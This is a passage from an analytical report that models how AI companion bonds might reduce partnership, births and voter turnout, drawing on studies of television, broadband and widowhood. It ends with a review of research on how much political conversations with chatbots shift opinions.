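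The high estimate is close to the 18-point fall over 30 years in the share of people in their early thirties who had ever married. It is also more than twice the larger 4G estimate. These comparisons are rough because those figures describe marriage, while the scenarios describe partnership. Still, an effect this large would be very unusual, and it depends on extreme values for both *b* and *d*.

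The estimates also leave out companionship users who have no primary bond with an AI. If a student goes on fewer dates because chatting with invented characters is easier, he may not find a partner, even if the AI never becomes the one he turns to first. The 4G estimates include any effect of fast mobile internet on anyone in the area, so they don't have this gap.

### When the people left behind look for someone else

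The calculation counts only the people who withdraw from human relationships because of an AI, not the people who would otherwise have been their partners. Suppose that, among 100 men and 100 women, three men and two women withdraw, and that all five would otherwise have had opposite-sex partners from outside this group of five. Their withdrawal leaves three women and two men without partners. If the two men form couples with two of the women, one woman remains single and the net loss is three couples. If none of the people left without partners finds a new one, the loss is five couples.

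Among these 200 people, losing 3 couples lowers the partnered share by 3 percentage points, and losing 5 lowers it by 5. The formula *b* × *d* gives a drop of only 2.5 points because it averages the withdrawal rates of men and women. It is exact only when equal numbers of men and women withdraw and everyone left behind finds another partner. Men report more romantic use of chatbots, so their withdrawal rate could well be higher.

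The next table assumes that men and women withdraw equally. The last column also assumes that people who withdraw are no more likely than anyone else to have been paired with each other.

| Scenario | Fall if everyone left behind finds a partner | Fall if none of them does |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.15 points | 0.3 points |
| Middle | 2 points | 3.9 points |
| High | 15 points | 25.5 points |

The actual effect is probably somewhere between the columns, because people adjust to a shortage of partners, but not equally well. As women overtook men at American colleges, graduate women kept up their marriage rates partly by marrying high-earning men without degrees. Chambers and colleagues found that marriage declined mostly among women without degrees. If many men stopped seeking partners because of AI, the women who stayed single might likewise be those with the fewest options, including many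 who had never used an AI companion.

### People who would have been single anyway

A forecaster who multiplies *b* by the share of bonded people without a partner, instead of by *d*, will count people who would have been single anyway. The worked example assumes that half of bonded people are in this group, so the forecaster would wrongly attribute their being single to AI.

| Scenario | Bonded people without a partner | Mistaken estimate | Correct estimate |
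|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 55% | 1.65 points | 0.15 points |
| Middle | 70% | 7 points | 2 points |
| High | 100% | 30 points | 15 points |

The mistake multiplies the low estimate by 11 but only doubles the high one. It therefore inflates the estimate most when AI has little effect, and could make a nearly harmless technology look like a serious threat to marriage.

### Delay and refusal

Someone who is single at 29 may marry at 33, so a survey taken early can overstate the lasting effect of AI bonds. In the earlier example, the woman had a 20% chance of finding a partner each year without an AI and about 13% with one. After five years, her chance of still being single would be 33% without the AI and 49% with it. After twenty years, it would be 1% and 6%. The difference would shrink from 16 points to 5, so most of the effect measured at five years would be delay.

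The 4G study has this problem because people born in 1994 were at most 29 in its last survey. Hudson and Moscoso Boedo acknowledge that delay alone could produce their result for young men's employment. In Bellou's data, marriage fell much more among people in their twenties than among people approaching 40, so most of the earlier decline was also delay.

That may be changing. The Institute for Family Studies' *1 in 3 a record share of young adults will never marry* reports that about 60% of 35-year-old men have ever married, down from 90% in 1980. Yet the unmarried people in the Wheatley survey who wanted to marry still expected to, at a median age of 33 for women and 35 for men, according to Deseret News. Some of them will stay unmarried despite wanting to marry.

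A delay in finding a partner lowers the partnered share while it lasts, so the estimates for 2040 rightly include people who will find a partner later. Assuming that those people will stay single for life would exaggerate the effects on births and on how many people grow old alone. Many AI romances may cause only a delay, since some of those that Chen and Hiniker studied ended within months. To tell delay from lifelong singlehood, researchers would have to follow people past 40, and the youngest adults in the 2040 estimate won't reach 40 until 2060.

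## Estimating the effect on births

Some people who go without a partner because of an AI will have children anyway, and others would never have had any. To get from a fall in the partnered share to a fall in births, a forecaster needs to know how much difference a partner makes:

fall in births per woman = *b* × *d* × *g*

The new term, *g*, is how many more children women with a partner have, on average, than women without one. Suppose women with partners average 2 children and women without average 0.5, so *g* is 1.5. If 2 women in every 100 have no partner because of AI, those 100 women have 3 fewer children in total, a fall of 0.03 births per woman.

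If *g* is 1.5, births per woman fall by about 0.002 in the low scenario, 0.03 in the middle scenario and 0.23 in the high scenario. Unlike *b* and *d*, *g* can be checked against existing data, and 1.5 turns out to be too high.

### The difference a partner makes

NCFMR (2025) used a government survey from 2024 to count the children of American women aged 40 to 44, most of whom will have no more children. "Single" means neither married nor living with a partner. The averages in the last column assume that women with three or more children have 3.5 on average.

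| Women aged 40–44 | No children | One | Two | Three or more | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Married | 11% | 17% | 39% | 33% | 2.1 |
| Living with a partner | 32% | 20% | 24% | 24% | 1.5 |
| Single, previously married | 12% | 19% | 36% | 33% | 2.1 |
| Single, never married | 48% | 20% | 15% | 18% | 1.1 |
| All single women | 32% | 20% | 24% | 25% | 1.6 |

Married and cohabiting women together average just over 2 children. This puts *g* at about 0.5 when they are compared with all single women, and about 0.9 when they are compared only with single women who never married.

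The second figure suits the forecast better. Previously married women have as many children as wives do, presumably because most had them before the marriage ended. If women leave their husbands for an AI at 41, the birth rate will hardly change. Births are at risk mainly when women never find a partner.

| Scenario | *g* = 1.5 (assumed) | *g* = 0.9 (never-married women) | *g* = 0.5 (all single women) |
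|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.0023 | 0.0014 | 0.0008 |
| Middle | 0.03 | 0.018 | 0.01 |
| High | 0.225 | 0.135 | 0.075 |

*g* may not stay at 0.9 until 2040. The same calculation for 2000 gives about 1.1, because 61% of never-married single women in their early forties were childless then, compared with 48% in 2024. If single motherhood keeps spreading, *g* will fall further. But teenage births have fallen to a record low, so women who reach 40 without marrying may become less likely to have had a child when they were young, which would raise *g*.

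### Compared with the fall already under way

The total fertility rate is the number of children a woman would have if current birth rates at each age held throughout her life. A Wall Street Journal calculation, carried by the Greek newspaper To Vima, puts the American rate at a record low of 1.57 in 2025. NCFMR's *Number of Children Ever Born to Women Aged 45-50, 2024* gives a rate of about 1.62 for 2023, so the rate has been falling by a little over 0.02 a year. CDC's *U.S. Births down 1% in 2025* (2026) reports that births fell by 1% in 2025, to 3,606,400.

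The next table compares each scenario with those figures, using a *g* of 0.9. In the third column, the number of women of childbearing age is held at its 2025 level.

| Scenario | Share of the 2025 rate | Fewer births a year | Equivalent at the recent pace of decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.1% | 3,000 | 3 weeks |
| Middle | 1.1% | 41,000 | 9 months |
| High | 8.6% | 310,000 | 6 years |

In the middle scenario, AI bonds would lower the birth rate by 2040 about as much as it now falls in a typical year. The high scenario would be a serious loss, but if the recent decline continued at the same pace, the rate would fall by more than twice as much over the same period without any AI bonds.

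That decline has other causes. In *What's Behind Declining Birth Rates in the U.S.?*, Bradley, Bradley and colleagues (2026) compare generations of women at the same age and find that the desire for children has dropped sharply, but only in Generation Z, and that having children has become more medically difficult.

As with partnership, the fall in births would nearly double if the people left behind found no other partner, reaching about 0.035 births per woman in the middle scenario and 0.23 in the high scenario. Whether they find one matters most if mainly men withdraw, because a man's bond with an AI lowers births only if some woman has fewer children as a result.

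### Why the estimate could be too high or too low

The value of *g* has its own selection problem. Some women who never married stayed single partly because they didn't want a family, so the gap between them and married women overstates the effect of having a partner. Part of the gap also exists because some couples marry when they are expecting a baby.

People drawn to AI bonds may also be less interested in having children than most, because those who want children have a stronger reason to keep looking for a partner. Suppose the women who lose a partner to an AI would have averaged 1.5 children with a partner, rather than 2, and average 1 without a partner. Then *g* is only 0.5, and the middle estimate falls from 0.018 to 0.01.

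The effect on births also depends on which women form these bonds. The Institute for Family Studies' *4 Million American Women Reach Ages 40 to 50 Without Children* shows that just under 4 million women in that age group have never married and about as many have never had a child, but the two groups are largely different people. Most of the never-married women have no bachelor's degree, while most of the childless women do. Having a partner seems to be much closer to a precondition for motherhood among women with degrees. From 2020 to 2024, only about 4% of first-time mothers with at least a bachelor's degree had neither a spouse nor a live-in partner, according to the U.S. Census Bureau. If AI bonds spread mainly among graduates, even the assumed 1.5 might not be far off.

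The formula could also underestimate the effect on births, because it leaves out people who keep a partner. Someone who spends most evenings confiding in an AI has less time and perhaps less affection for a spouse, and the couple may stop at one child or have none. If each bonded person with a human partner had 0.2 fewer children, the middle estimate would rise by a third. The low estimate would triple, because few people lose a partner in that scenario and most of the effect would come from couples. Nobody has measured the effect on couples, and 0.2 is only an illustration.

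Births can also fall among couples. The Carsey School of Public Policy's *Factors Contributing to the Demographic Cliff* attributes much of the rise in childlessness to lower marriage rates, but finds that more married women are childless than past trends would predict.

Norms could matter even more. If people see fewer of their friends having babies, they may want fewer themselves, whether or not they have used an AI companion. In the middle scenario, AI bonds directly reduce births by about one for every 55 women, and a slight drop in the number of children women want overall could easily reduce births by as much or more.

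### Births delayed and births never had

The total fertility rate falls when women have fewer children, but also when they have the same number later. If ten women put off having a baby from 2039 to 2041, births fall in 2039 and recover in 2041, and no family ends up smaller. A drop in the rate soon after AI companions spread could therefore be temporary.

Much of the current decline in births seems to come from women having children later. NPR's *U.S. birth rate drops to record low* (2026) reports that the birth rate fell by 6% in 2025 among women aged 20 to 24 but rose among those aged 30 to 45. The Institute for Family Studies found that women aged 40 to 50 in 2024 had had an average of 1.96 children, well above the yearly rate of 1.57. That gap will not close completely, though, because these women had most of their children when birth rates were higher at younger ages.

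Childlessness rose between 2014 and 2024 in every age group except women aged 45 to 50, where it fell from 16.7% to 14.9%. The U.S. Census Bureau's *While Share of Younger Women Without Children Increased, More Women Had Children* (2025) takes this as a sign that more women had children as they entered their late forties, but the figures compare two different generations, and the later one could have had its children at any age. The figures do show that a generation can postpone children without more of its members ending up childless. But childlessness among women aged 40 to 44 rose by 23% over the same decade, so more of the next generation may end up childless.

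Delay also reduces births more than marriages, because people can marry at any age but cannot have children at any age. Suppose the woman in the earlier example, whose yearly chance of finding a partner fell from 20% to about 13%, starts looking at 27. Her average wait rises from five years to about seven and a half, and her chance of still being single at 40 rises from about 5% to 16%. If she marries someone she meets at 42, the number of marriages recovers fully, but she may have no children. If she meets him at 35 rather than 32, she may have one child instead of two.

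An AI romance that lasts from age 22 to 24 therefore probably prevents no births, while one that lasts from 34 to 39 could prevent all the births a woman would have had. To tell delayed births from lost ones, researchers need to count how many children women have had by about age 45, which the youngest adults in the 2040 estimate will reach in 2065. Before then, a fall in births among women in their twenties followed by a rise among those in their thirties would point to delay.

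### What television and broadband did to births

Older media have affected births, mostly by changing what people wanted. The best evidence comes from Brazil, where the total fertility rate fell from 5.8 in 1970 to 2.9 in 1991 although the government had no policy to reduce it. The television network Rede Globo had a near monopoly on making the country's soap operas, which showed very small families. Across 115 of them, 72% of the main female characters aged 50 or below had no children and 21% had one.

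Globo's signal reached different places in different years. *Soap Operas and Fertility* (La Ferrara, Chong and Duryea, 2008) treats this timing as a natural experiment, as if it had been randomly assigned, and compares births across 3,475 areas before and after the signal arrived. Coverage lowered a woman's chance of giving birth in a given year by 0.6 percentage points, a 6% drop, which is about the same effect as two more years of schooling.

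Several checks support a causal effect. Births began to fall only after Globo arrived, and its future arrival did not predict current births. The spread of a rival network that relied on imported programmes had no significant effect, so it is unlikely that births fell just because people spent their evenings watching television. Parents in areas with the signal were more likely to name children after characters in that year's soap operas, and the effect on births was stronger among women close in age to the heroines.

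Most of the decline came from women having fewer children rather than having them later. Coverage had no significant effect on births among women under 25, but it lowered births by 8% among those aged 25 to 34 and by 11% among those aged 35 to 44. Women seem to have started families at the usual age and stopped sooner.

A 6% reduction from Brazil's 1991 rate is about 0.17 births per woman, which is small beside a national decline of half but larger than the 0.135 in the high scenario. It also didn't depend on viewers preferring fictional characters to husbands. An effect on norms could therefore be larger than anything the formula captures. AI companions would have a harder time changing norms, because soap operas showed the same small families to most of the country, whereas companions talk to each user privately and would have to treat parenthood in a similar way across millions of conversations.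 Brazilian families in the 1970s also had much more room to shrink than American ones do now.

In India, Jensen and Oster surveyed 180 villages between 2001 and 2003, when 21 of them gained cable television. They also found that fertility fell where cable arrived, and that women's autonomy rose. The study was short and few villages gained cable, so it is weaker evidence than two decades of Brazilian censuses. It can't show whether women ended up with smaller families or only waited longer between births.

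The American case is the best known but the least reliable. MTV's *16 and Pregnant*, first broadcast in 2009, followed teenagers through late pregnancy and early motherhood. Kearney and Levine (2014), in *Media Influences on Social Outcomes*, estimated that the programme reduced teenage births by 4.3% in its first 18 months, which would be 24% of the decline in that period. They also found more internet searches and tweets about contraception and abortion. Because the programme began everywhere at once, they could not compare areas with and without it. They instead compared places where more and fewer young people watched it, using MTV's earlier ratings to predict the programme's audience.

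This method works only if teenage births would otherwise have followed the same trend in both kinds of place. Jaeger, Joyce and Kaestner (2016), in *Does Reality TV Induce Real Effects?*, tested that by pretending that the programme had started in earlier years. Of 19 tests that used only data from before the programme, 10 produced a statistically significant "effect", and nearly all the estimates were about as large as the original one. Teenage births were evidently already falling faster where MTV was popular. Jaeger and colleagues called the original results "uninformative". Kearney and Levine published a reply, and another paper discusses problems in both, but a method that finds effects before the programme existed is a poor basis for a forecast. Even if the 4.3% were correct, it would mostly concern unplanned pregnancies, and many of those teenagers may have had a child later.

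The demographer Francesco Billari and co-authors found that broadband in Germany raised births among highly educated women aged 25 and over, apparently because working from home made it easier to combine a job with children. They found no such increase among less educated women. A technology that takes up people's evenings can still raise births if it gives parents time or flexibility, but an AI companion does not obviously do either.

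### Predictions that births will fall

Daniel Hess, a pronatalist researcher, argues in the Institute for Family Studies' *What Will Artificial Intelligence Do to Birthrates?* that AI will probably lower births, as he believes contraception, television and smartphones did. He thinks AI companions will add to the decline even if users treat them only as entertainment. But he admits that nobody knows whether companions will draw a significant share of young people away from dating.

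The Brazilian study supports Hess's claim that television reduced births, but not his suggestion that people watched it instead of having sex, since the rival network had no effect. His evidence on phones is weaker. He notes that the Amish groups with the most children are those that avoid phones completely, but groups that strict about phones are likely to be strict about contraception and women's work too. The finding that 4G coverage lowered marriage rates among young adults is better evidence, although some of them may just be marrying later.

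The social scientist Alice Evans argues that because births are falling in countries with very different economies, a shared cause such as games, streaming and social media is more likely than local ones (Mikhail, 2025, *Expert blames phones as a driving factor for the declining birth rate*). She says these pastimes keep young people at home, where they never learn to "bond and charm and woo". Singlehood accounts for much of the rise in American childlessness, but Evans's explanation does not cover the increase in married women without children or the growing medical difficulties that Bradley and colleagues found.

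Brad Wilcox of the Institute for Family Studies expects AI to destroy young people's jobs while its entertainment keeps them from dating, and together these "push marriage and fertility to new lows". A forecaster needs to separate the two, because the job losses would happen even if nobody grew attached to an AI. *Artificial intelligence and fertility* (Adserà 2025) describes several ways AI could affect births without such attachment. Unemployment and insecure work tend to reduce births, and AI could make both more common for some workers while raising pay for others. It could improve the success rate of fertility treatment, though perhaps mainly for people who can afford it. Dating apps may pair more people with partners of similar education, and personalised feeds may change people's ideas about the right time to have children. Household machines might give parents more time, but experts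 in one survey thought only 28% of time spent on care could be automated within a decade, compared with 44% for housework. Some of these effects would raise births and others would lower them, and none belongs in *b* × *d* × *g*.

### Predictions that births will hold up or rise

Elon Musk, whose company xAI offers a companion character called Ani, expects the opposite of what Hess and Wilcox expect. The New York Times' *Elon Musk gambles on sexualised AI companions* reports that he wrote of AI in August 2025, "I predict — counter-intuitively — that it will increase the birth rate!" According to Futurism, he did not explain the prediction but added that "we're gonna program it that way". He has also said that companions will strengthen people's real-world connections.

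Companions could raise births in two ways. The first is by helping more people find a partner than they keep from finding one, though no trial has shown this. Even if 10% of people had a primary bond with an AI and one in ten of them found a partner because of it, this would add only about 0.009 births per woman, less than half the recent annual decline.

The second way is persuasion, which is presumably what Musk meant by programming. The best reason to take it seriously is that Brazil's soap operas led people to have fewer children by making small families attractive. An AI would have to do the opposite, by making people who do not want children want them, or making others want them sooner, when many also cite cost as a reason not to have them. It would also be odd for a company to sell an AI partner that urges its users to find a human one. Musk's prediction is possible, but it depends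 on a design that nobody has shown to work.

Others think that births might not fall even if AI lovers became common, because people do not need romance to have children. In many societies people married mainly to raise a family, and some friends now have children together without being a couple. They argue that two people who each get affection from an AI might even be steadier parents, because they would have no romance with each other that could fail.

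Among never-married women in their early forties, 52% are mothers, but many of them were probably in a relationship when they had their children, so the figure is not evidence that people readily plan families without a partner. A better guide to how rare that still is may be found among graduate first-time mothers, of whom 4% have no spouse or live-in partner, although this group would include those raising a child with a friend who lives elsewhere.

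If the practice spread, it would lower *g*. If half of the women who lost a partner to an AI each had one more child with a friend than they otherwise would have, *g* would fall from 0.9 to 0.4, and the high estimate would fall from 0.135 births per woman to 0.06. That would be a very large change in how people form families, and it would have to happen among people who had already found an AI easier to be with than a person.

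## Estimating the effect on civic participation

Married people vote more often than people who are widowed, divorced or have never married. If AI bonds reduce the number of couples, they may therefore reduce the number of voters. They could also weaken clubs and local campaigns by taking up the evenings of people who still have a partner.

Civic participation here means voting, volunteering, belonging to associations and attending meetings. Voting is the easiest to measure, because officials record who voted. For the others, researchers mostly rely on what people report, and they have to decide what counts. For example, they must decide how to classify someone who pays a party subscription but never goes to a meeting, or someone who helps at a food bank every week without joining anything.

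### Time, invitations and company

An evening with an AI reduces attendance at a club only if the person would otherwise have gone. In the Gallup survey of 15- to 22-year-olds that Gault describes, six in ten said they often or always scroll through online content when they are lonely. Replacing an hour of that scrolling with an AI companion would not reduce participation in clubs.

Invitations may matter as much as free time. In *Voice and Equality* (1995), the political scientists Sidney Verba, Kay Lehman Schlozman and Henry Brady gave three reasons why people stay out of politics: they can't take part, they don't want to, or nobody asked them. People who see less of their friends will hear about fewer meetings, and fewer people will ask them to come.

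Experiments show how much other people affect whether someone votes. *Widowhood Effects in Voter Participation* (Hobbs, Christakis and Fowler) describes an experiment in which David Nickerson ran a get-out-the-vote campaign among two-person households. When the campaign made one person more likely to vote, 60% of the increase passed to the other. In another experiment, researchers told people that their neighbours would be shown whether they had voted, and turnout rose by 8 percentage points.

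A partner can ask someone to vote and go with them to the polls. Some people would willingly vote with company but wouldn't go alone. The turnout gap between married and single people doesn't prove that partners increase voting, because reliable voters may be more likely to marry, and people tend to marry someone with similar habits.

### Voting after a spouse dies

The death of a spouse is a better test because the survivor loses a voting partner without choosing to. Hobbs and colleagues linked California's voter records to Social Security death records and found about 60,000 people who had lost a spouse around three elections in 2009 and 2010. They compared these survivors with 5.8 million people whose spouse was alive, matching them on age, sex, party and past voting. The records do not include marital status, so the researchers inferred it from a shared surname and address, and a few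 of the "couples" may have been siblings.

Turnout among people whose spouse died fell steeply in the weeks before the death and was about 22 points lower when the death came close to election day. It partly recovered over about three months, then levelled off at 9.1 points below the comparison group's turnout of 83%. About one in nine widowed people who would otherwise have voted did not. The lasting effect was almost the same for men and women.

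Grief and poor health could explain some of this, but they can't easily explain why the loss depended on how often the dead spouse had voted.

| Before the death, the spouse had voted | Later fall in the survivor's turnout |
|---|---|
| Less often than the survivor | 5.2 points |
| Equally often | 9.1 points |
| More often than the survivor | 14.5 points |

A year or more before the death, turnout in all three groups was within 3 points of turnout in their comparison groups. The survivors whose turnout fell most seem to have relied on a keener voter to get them to the polls. About half of the survivors who shared a home with another registered voter returned to their old voting habits within a year and a half, compared with 20% to 30% of those who lived alone.

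The effect of widowhood on whether a 75-year-old woman votes is a rough guide to the effect of never finding a partner on a 30-year-old man. The effect on him could be smaller because he has no bereavement to recover from. But it could also be larger, because he may never pick up the habit of voting from a partner who is keen on it, and in California the effect of widowhood was larger for people under 65 than for older people. None of the three elections studied was presidential, and the effect may be smaller in presidential years, when friends, campaigners and the news may provide some of the encouragement to vote that a spouse would have given.

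Hobbs and colleagues used lower values to estimate the national loss of votes, because they allowed for recovery over time. They assumed that turnout fell by 6 points among widowed voters and 3 points among divorced or separated ones, which came to 1.1 million lost votes in a non-presidential election.

### Television and village groups

Robert Putnam's *Bowling Alone* (2000) makes the best-known case that home entertainment weakens civic life. Putnam documented a decline in American civic engagement and trust that began in the 1960s and accelerated in the 1990s, and argued that television had played a major part. But people who like staying in watch more television, so heavy viewers might join fewer clubs even if television had no effect on them. Olken notes in *Do Television and Radio Destroy Social Capital?* (2009) that Putnam acknowledged how little causal evidence there was. For causal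 evidence, Putnam relied on a single study of three isolated Canadian communities that got television in the 1970s.

Later research supports at least part of the claim. *Surfing Alone?*, by Bauernschuster, Falck and Woessmann, cites Matthew Gentzkow's finding that the arrival of television in the United States significantly reduced voter turnout. For clubs and associations, the strongest evidence comes from Indonesia, where mountains block television signals to some villages but not to others nearby.

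Olken surveyed more than 600 villages on Java. Each extra television channel a village could receive was associated with about seven more minutes of television a day and seven more minutes of radio, since places with good television reception usually have good radio reception too. Each extra channel was also associated with about 7% fewer social groups (villages had 179 on average), and with the typical adult taking part in about 4% fewer kinds of activity over three months. Neighbourhood associations, school committees and savings groups had some of the largest declines, and people did not make up for them with informal gatherings.

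A second test produced a similar result. Private television spread unevenly across Indonesia after 1993, and each new channel lowered the chance that someone took part in any social organisation by 2.4 percentage points.

These losses did not lead to worse local government, at least by the measures available. All the villages were building a road, and better reception lowered attendance at the meetings that planned and monitored the work. But just as many people spoke at those meetings as in villages with worse reception, and no more money went missing. The people who stopped coming may have been those who hadn't spoken anyway. A forecast that attendance will fall therefore doesn't by itself imply that decisions will get worse.

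### Why the broadband studies disagree

Broadband is a closer precedent than television, because people use it for conversation as well as entertainment. It also offers several natural experiments. Early broadband ran over copper telephone wires, which weaken a digital signal over distance, so houses far from their telephone exchange had slow internet or none. Engineers had chosen the exchange sites decades earlier, considering only voice calls.

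*Broadband Internet and social capital* (Geraci, Nardotto and colleagues, 2022) used homes' distances from their telephone exchange to study British households between 1997 and 2017. Once broadband spread, people who lived 1.8 kilometres nearer their exchange became 4.7% less likely to take part in any organisation, a fall of about 1.3 percentage points given average participation of 28%. Participation fell by 19% in political parties and by 10.3% in voluntary service groups. The study found no significant effect on participation in professional associations, or on how often people met friends or talked to neighbours.

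The direction of the British result is more convincing than its size. Living 1.8 kilometres nearer the exchange raised the share of people with broadband at home by only about 0.9 percentage points, which is less than the fall in participation. Faster connections may have changed the habits of people who already had broadband. The increase in broadband may also have been larger than measured, since Geraci and colleagues consider the survey answers about it unreliable, or the estimated fall in participation may be too large.

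In East Germany, a technical mistake left some households unable to get broadband. After reunification, the state telephone company served 11% of households with optical lines, which were the most modern available but later proved incompatible with broadband. Bauernschuster and colleagues found that people who could get broadband did not volunteer less, take less part in politics or see less of their friends than people in the areas with optical lines. If anything, they were more active. The comparison covered only about 3,000 people, so it could have missed a moderate decline in these activities.

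Official turnout figures for East Germany are more precise, and make it unlikely that a 10-point rise in the share of households able to get broadband lowered turnout by more than 0.19 points. Deutsche Telekom, which sells broadband, partly funded the research, but this is less of a concern with official election results than it would be with the company's own survey.

Other studies do find lower turnout. In *E-lections*, Falck, Gold and Heblich (2014) found that broadband reduced turnout in West Germany but not in the East, and mainly in state and federal elections. In *Politics 2.0*, Campante, Durante and Sobbrio (2018) found a substantial fall in turnout at Italian parliamentary elections up to 2008. But in *Internet and Voting in the Web 2.0 Era*, Poy and Schueller (2016) found that a local broadband policy increased turnout, and Czernich found that broadband increased turnout in Germany.

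Differences in what people did online probably explain some of the disagreement. In 2005, British users were more likely than Germans to go online for shopping, games and other private entertainment. Germans were more likely to use the internet to follow public affairs or keep in touch with people, and they were already more active in associations. Geraci and colleagues suggest that broadband therefore drew Britons away from civic life and gave Germans new ways to take part. The West German results also fit this explanation. Falck and colleagues link the fall in turnout to people spending more time on entertainment and less on television, which was the main source of national political news.

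But this explanation was proposed after the results were known, and Britain and Germany differ in many other ways. Timing may also matter. In Italy, the early effect was negative, but social media later seems to have revived interest in politics, which could explain the change. Yet the British effect was about the same before and after 2010. Neither explanation can account for the disagreement between Czernich (2012) and Falck et al. (2014). Both studies used similar quirks of Germany's telephone network but reached opposite conclusions about turnout, so the difference must come from their methods.

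An AI companion is more like private entertainment than a local news site, so the British and West German results are probably the better guide. They suggest that people would withdraw from party branches and volunteer groups before they withdrew from friends.

### Help with learning and organising

AI could also make it easier to take part in civic life. A tenant who wants to fight a rent increase can ask an assistant which committee decides, when it meets and how to word an objection. In the Gallup survey, 82% of young people had used AI to find information and 68% had asked it for advice, compared with 33% who had used it as a companion. The figures do not show how much of this use concerned public life.

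Making information easier to get doesn't always increase turnout. The internet made political news much easier to find, but turnout in West Germany fell because many people preferred entertainment. Widows in California could find out the election date as easily as before, but they had lost the person who went to vote with them.

There is stronger evidence that making organising easier increases participation. Geraci and colleagues describe research which found that the spread of VK, a Russian social network, increased participation in the 2011 protests by making them easier to coordinate. But VK connected protesters with one another, whereas an AI companion connects each user with itself. An AI assistant can write a leaflet and draw up a rota, but someone still has to persuade the neighbours to come. An AI could also encourage participation itself by reminding its users to vote, but its provider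 would then have some influence over who voted.

As with dating advice, none of these benefits requires a primary bond, so a forecaster should estimate them separately.

### The turnout estimate

The calculation adds the effect of losing a partner to the effect of losing time and invitations:

fall in turnout = (*b* × *d* × *p*) + (*b* × *t*)

Here *p* is how much lacking a partner lowers voter turnout, in percentage points, and *t* is how much turnout falls among bonded people because they go out less and fewer people ask them to take part. Someone who loses a partner to an AI counts in both terms.

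Suppose *p* is 10 points and *t* is 2. In the middle scenario, 2% of adults aged 20 to 39 have no partner because of AI, which lowers turnout in that age group by 0.2 points. The 10% with a primary bond lower it by another 0.2, for a total of 0.4.

Using the widowhood study's measured value of 9.1 for *p* barely changes the total. The assumed value of *t*, two points, is harder to replace. If the East German limit of 0.19 points held as broadband availability rose from zero to universal, turnout would fall by at most 1.9 points, and the best estimate was no fall. The effect on actual users could have been larger, since not every household that could get broadband bought it. Two points therefore remains an assumption, and zero would be just as easy to defend.

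| Scenario | Have no partner because of AI | Fall from lost partners | Fall from lost time and invitations | Total fall in turnout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.15% | 0.01 points | 0.06 points | 0.07 points |
| Middle | 2% | 0.18 points | 0.20 points | 0.38 points |
| High | 15% | 1.4 points | 0.6 points | 2.0 points |

These figures apply only to people aged 20 to 39. If this age group makes up a third of the electorate and nobody older is affected, national turnout in the middle scenario falls by about 0.13 percentage points. For comparison, average turnout in German municipalities fell by 8.4 points between the elections of 1995–99 and those of 2004–08.

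Other reasonable values of *p* do not change the middle estimate of 0.38 points much. It falls to 0.26 with the 3 points that Hobbs and colleagues assumed for divorced people, and rises to 0.49 with the 14.5 points for people who lost a keener voter. If the people whom AI users would have married also stay single, the middle estimate rises from 0.38 to about 0.55.

Selection could distort the estimate far more. Suppose a survey found that people with AI bonds voted 15 points less often than others of the same age. Multiplying that gap by the 10% of people with such bonds would give a 1.5-point fall in turnout, four times the middle estimate. But many of those people would have been unlikely to vote even without an AI.

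Associations may lose more participation than elections, because voting takes about an hour every year or two, while a choir needs its members every week. In Java, each extra minute a day of television and radio was associated with people taking part in 0.3% fewer kinds of social activity. If an hour a day with an AI had the same effect per minute, each bonded person would take part in 18% fewer kinds, and the total for the age group would fall by 1.8% in the middle scenario. This extrapolates far beyond the Javanese result, which was based on 14 minutes a day in villages. It also assumes that the hour would displace the same mix of activities as television did there, but many people who take up an AI companion would otherwise have spent that hour on a screen.

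## Estimating the effect on political opinions and votes

A small fall in turnout changes an election only if the people who stay at home would have voted differently from everyone else. An AI that changes people's opinions could affect the result even if they all still vote. Researchers have good measurements of how much a political conversation with an AI changes people's opinions, rough measurements of how many people have such conversations, and almost no measurements of how much a bond with the AI adds to that effect.

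### How many people discuss politics with an AI

According to Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on ‘The Rise of AI Companions’* (2026), 11% of the companionship users surveyed had used AI to explore whom or what to vote for. Since 27% of adults online count as companionship users, this group is about 3% of adults online.

People who use AI only for practical purposes can also ask it about an election, so the total is higher. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 American adults from late September 2026. 21% had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or ballot issue, but only 10% had used or planned to use it to decide whom to vote for. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) reports that when Pew asked 5,273 adults a few weeks later what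 they were already doing, 8% said they were using chatbots for information about the elections. Part of the gap between 21% and 8% is probably people who planned to ask but hadn't yet.

The people who ask chatbots about candidates may also be hard to persuade. *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?*, from the newsletter caucusai, reports a poll in which 9% of undecided voters said they were likely to use a chatbot to learn about candidates, compared with 15% of those voting for Democrats and 17% of those voting for Republicans.

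Even users who raise politics with an AI seldom do so. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) cites Anthropic's analysis of 250,000 American conversations with its chatbot Claude in the last week of September 2026. About 0.5% concerned elections or voting, and only one in 10,000 included a request for a voting recommendation. This is compatible with the polls, because someone who asks about the ballot in one of 200 conversations during an election season counts as a political user in a poll, even though that is only 0.5% of their conversations. Politics, public policy and social issues together came up in nearly 6% of conversations. This broader figure also matters because an AI can influence someone's view of rent control without either of them mentioning an election.

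### What one conversation can do

In the usual experiment, researchers pay people to discuss an issue with a chatbot instructed to change their minds, and ask for their opinion before and after the conversation. Two very large studies of this kind appeared in December 2025.

Smithsonian magazine's *Can chatting with an AI bot shift our political beliefs* describes a study that Hause Lin and colleagues published in *Nature*. Trump supporters who talked with a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved almost four points towards her, and Harris supporters who talked with one arguing for Donald Trump moved more than two points towards him. In Canada and Poland, candidate ratings moved by about ten points. PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions* adds that about a third of the shift remained weeks later, and that the chatbots were less than half as persuasive when the researchers stopped them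 from using facts and evidence.

In the other study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (*Science*, 2025), almost 77,000 people in Britain discussed more than 700 issues with 19 models. Talking with GPT-4o moved opinions by about 10 points on a 100-point scale, which was 2.9 points (41%) more than reading a message it had written. Roughly two fifths of the conversation's effect remained a month later.

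According to LSE's *Chatbots can influence political views, new study finds* (2025), arguments containing many facts persuaded people most, but the more facts the AI supplied, the less accurate those facts tended to be. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive. Giving it personal information about the user made much less difference.

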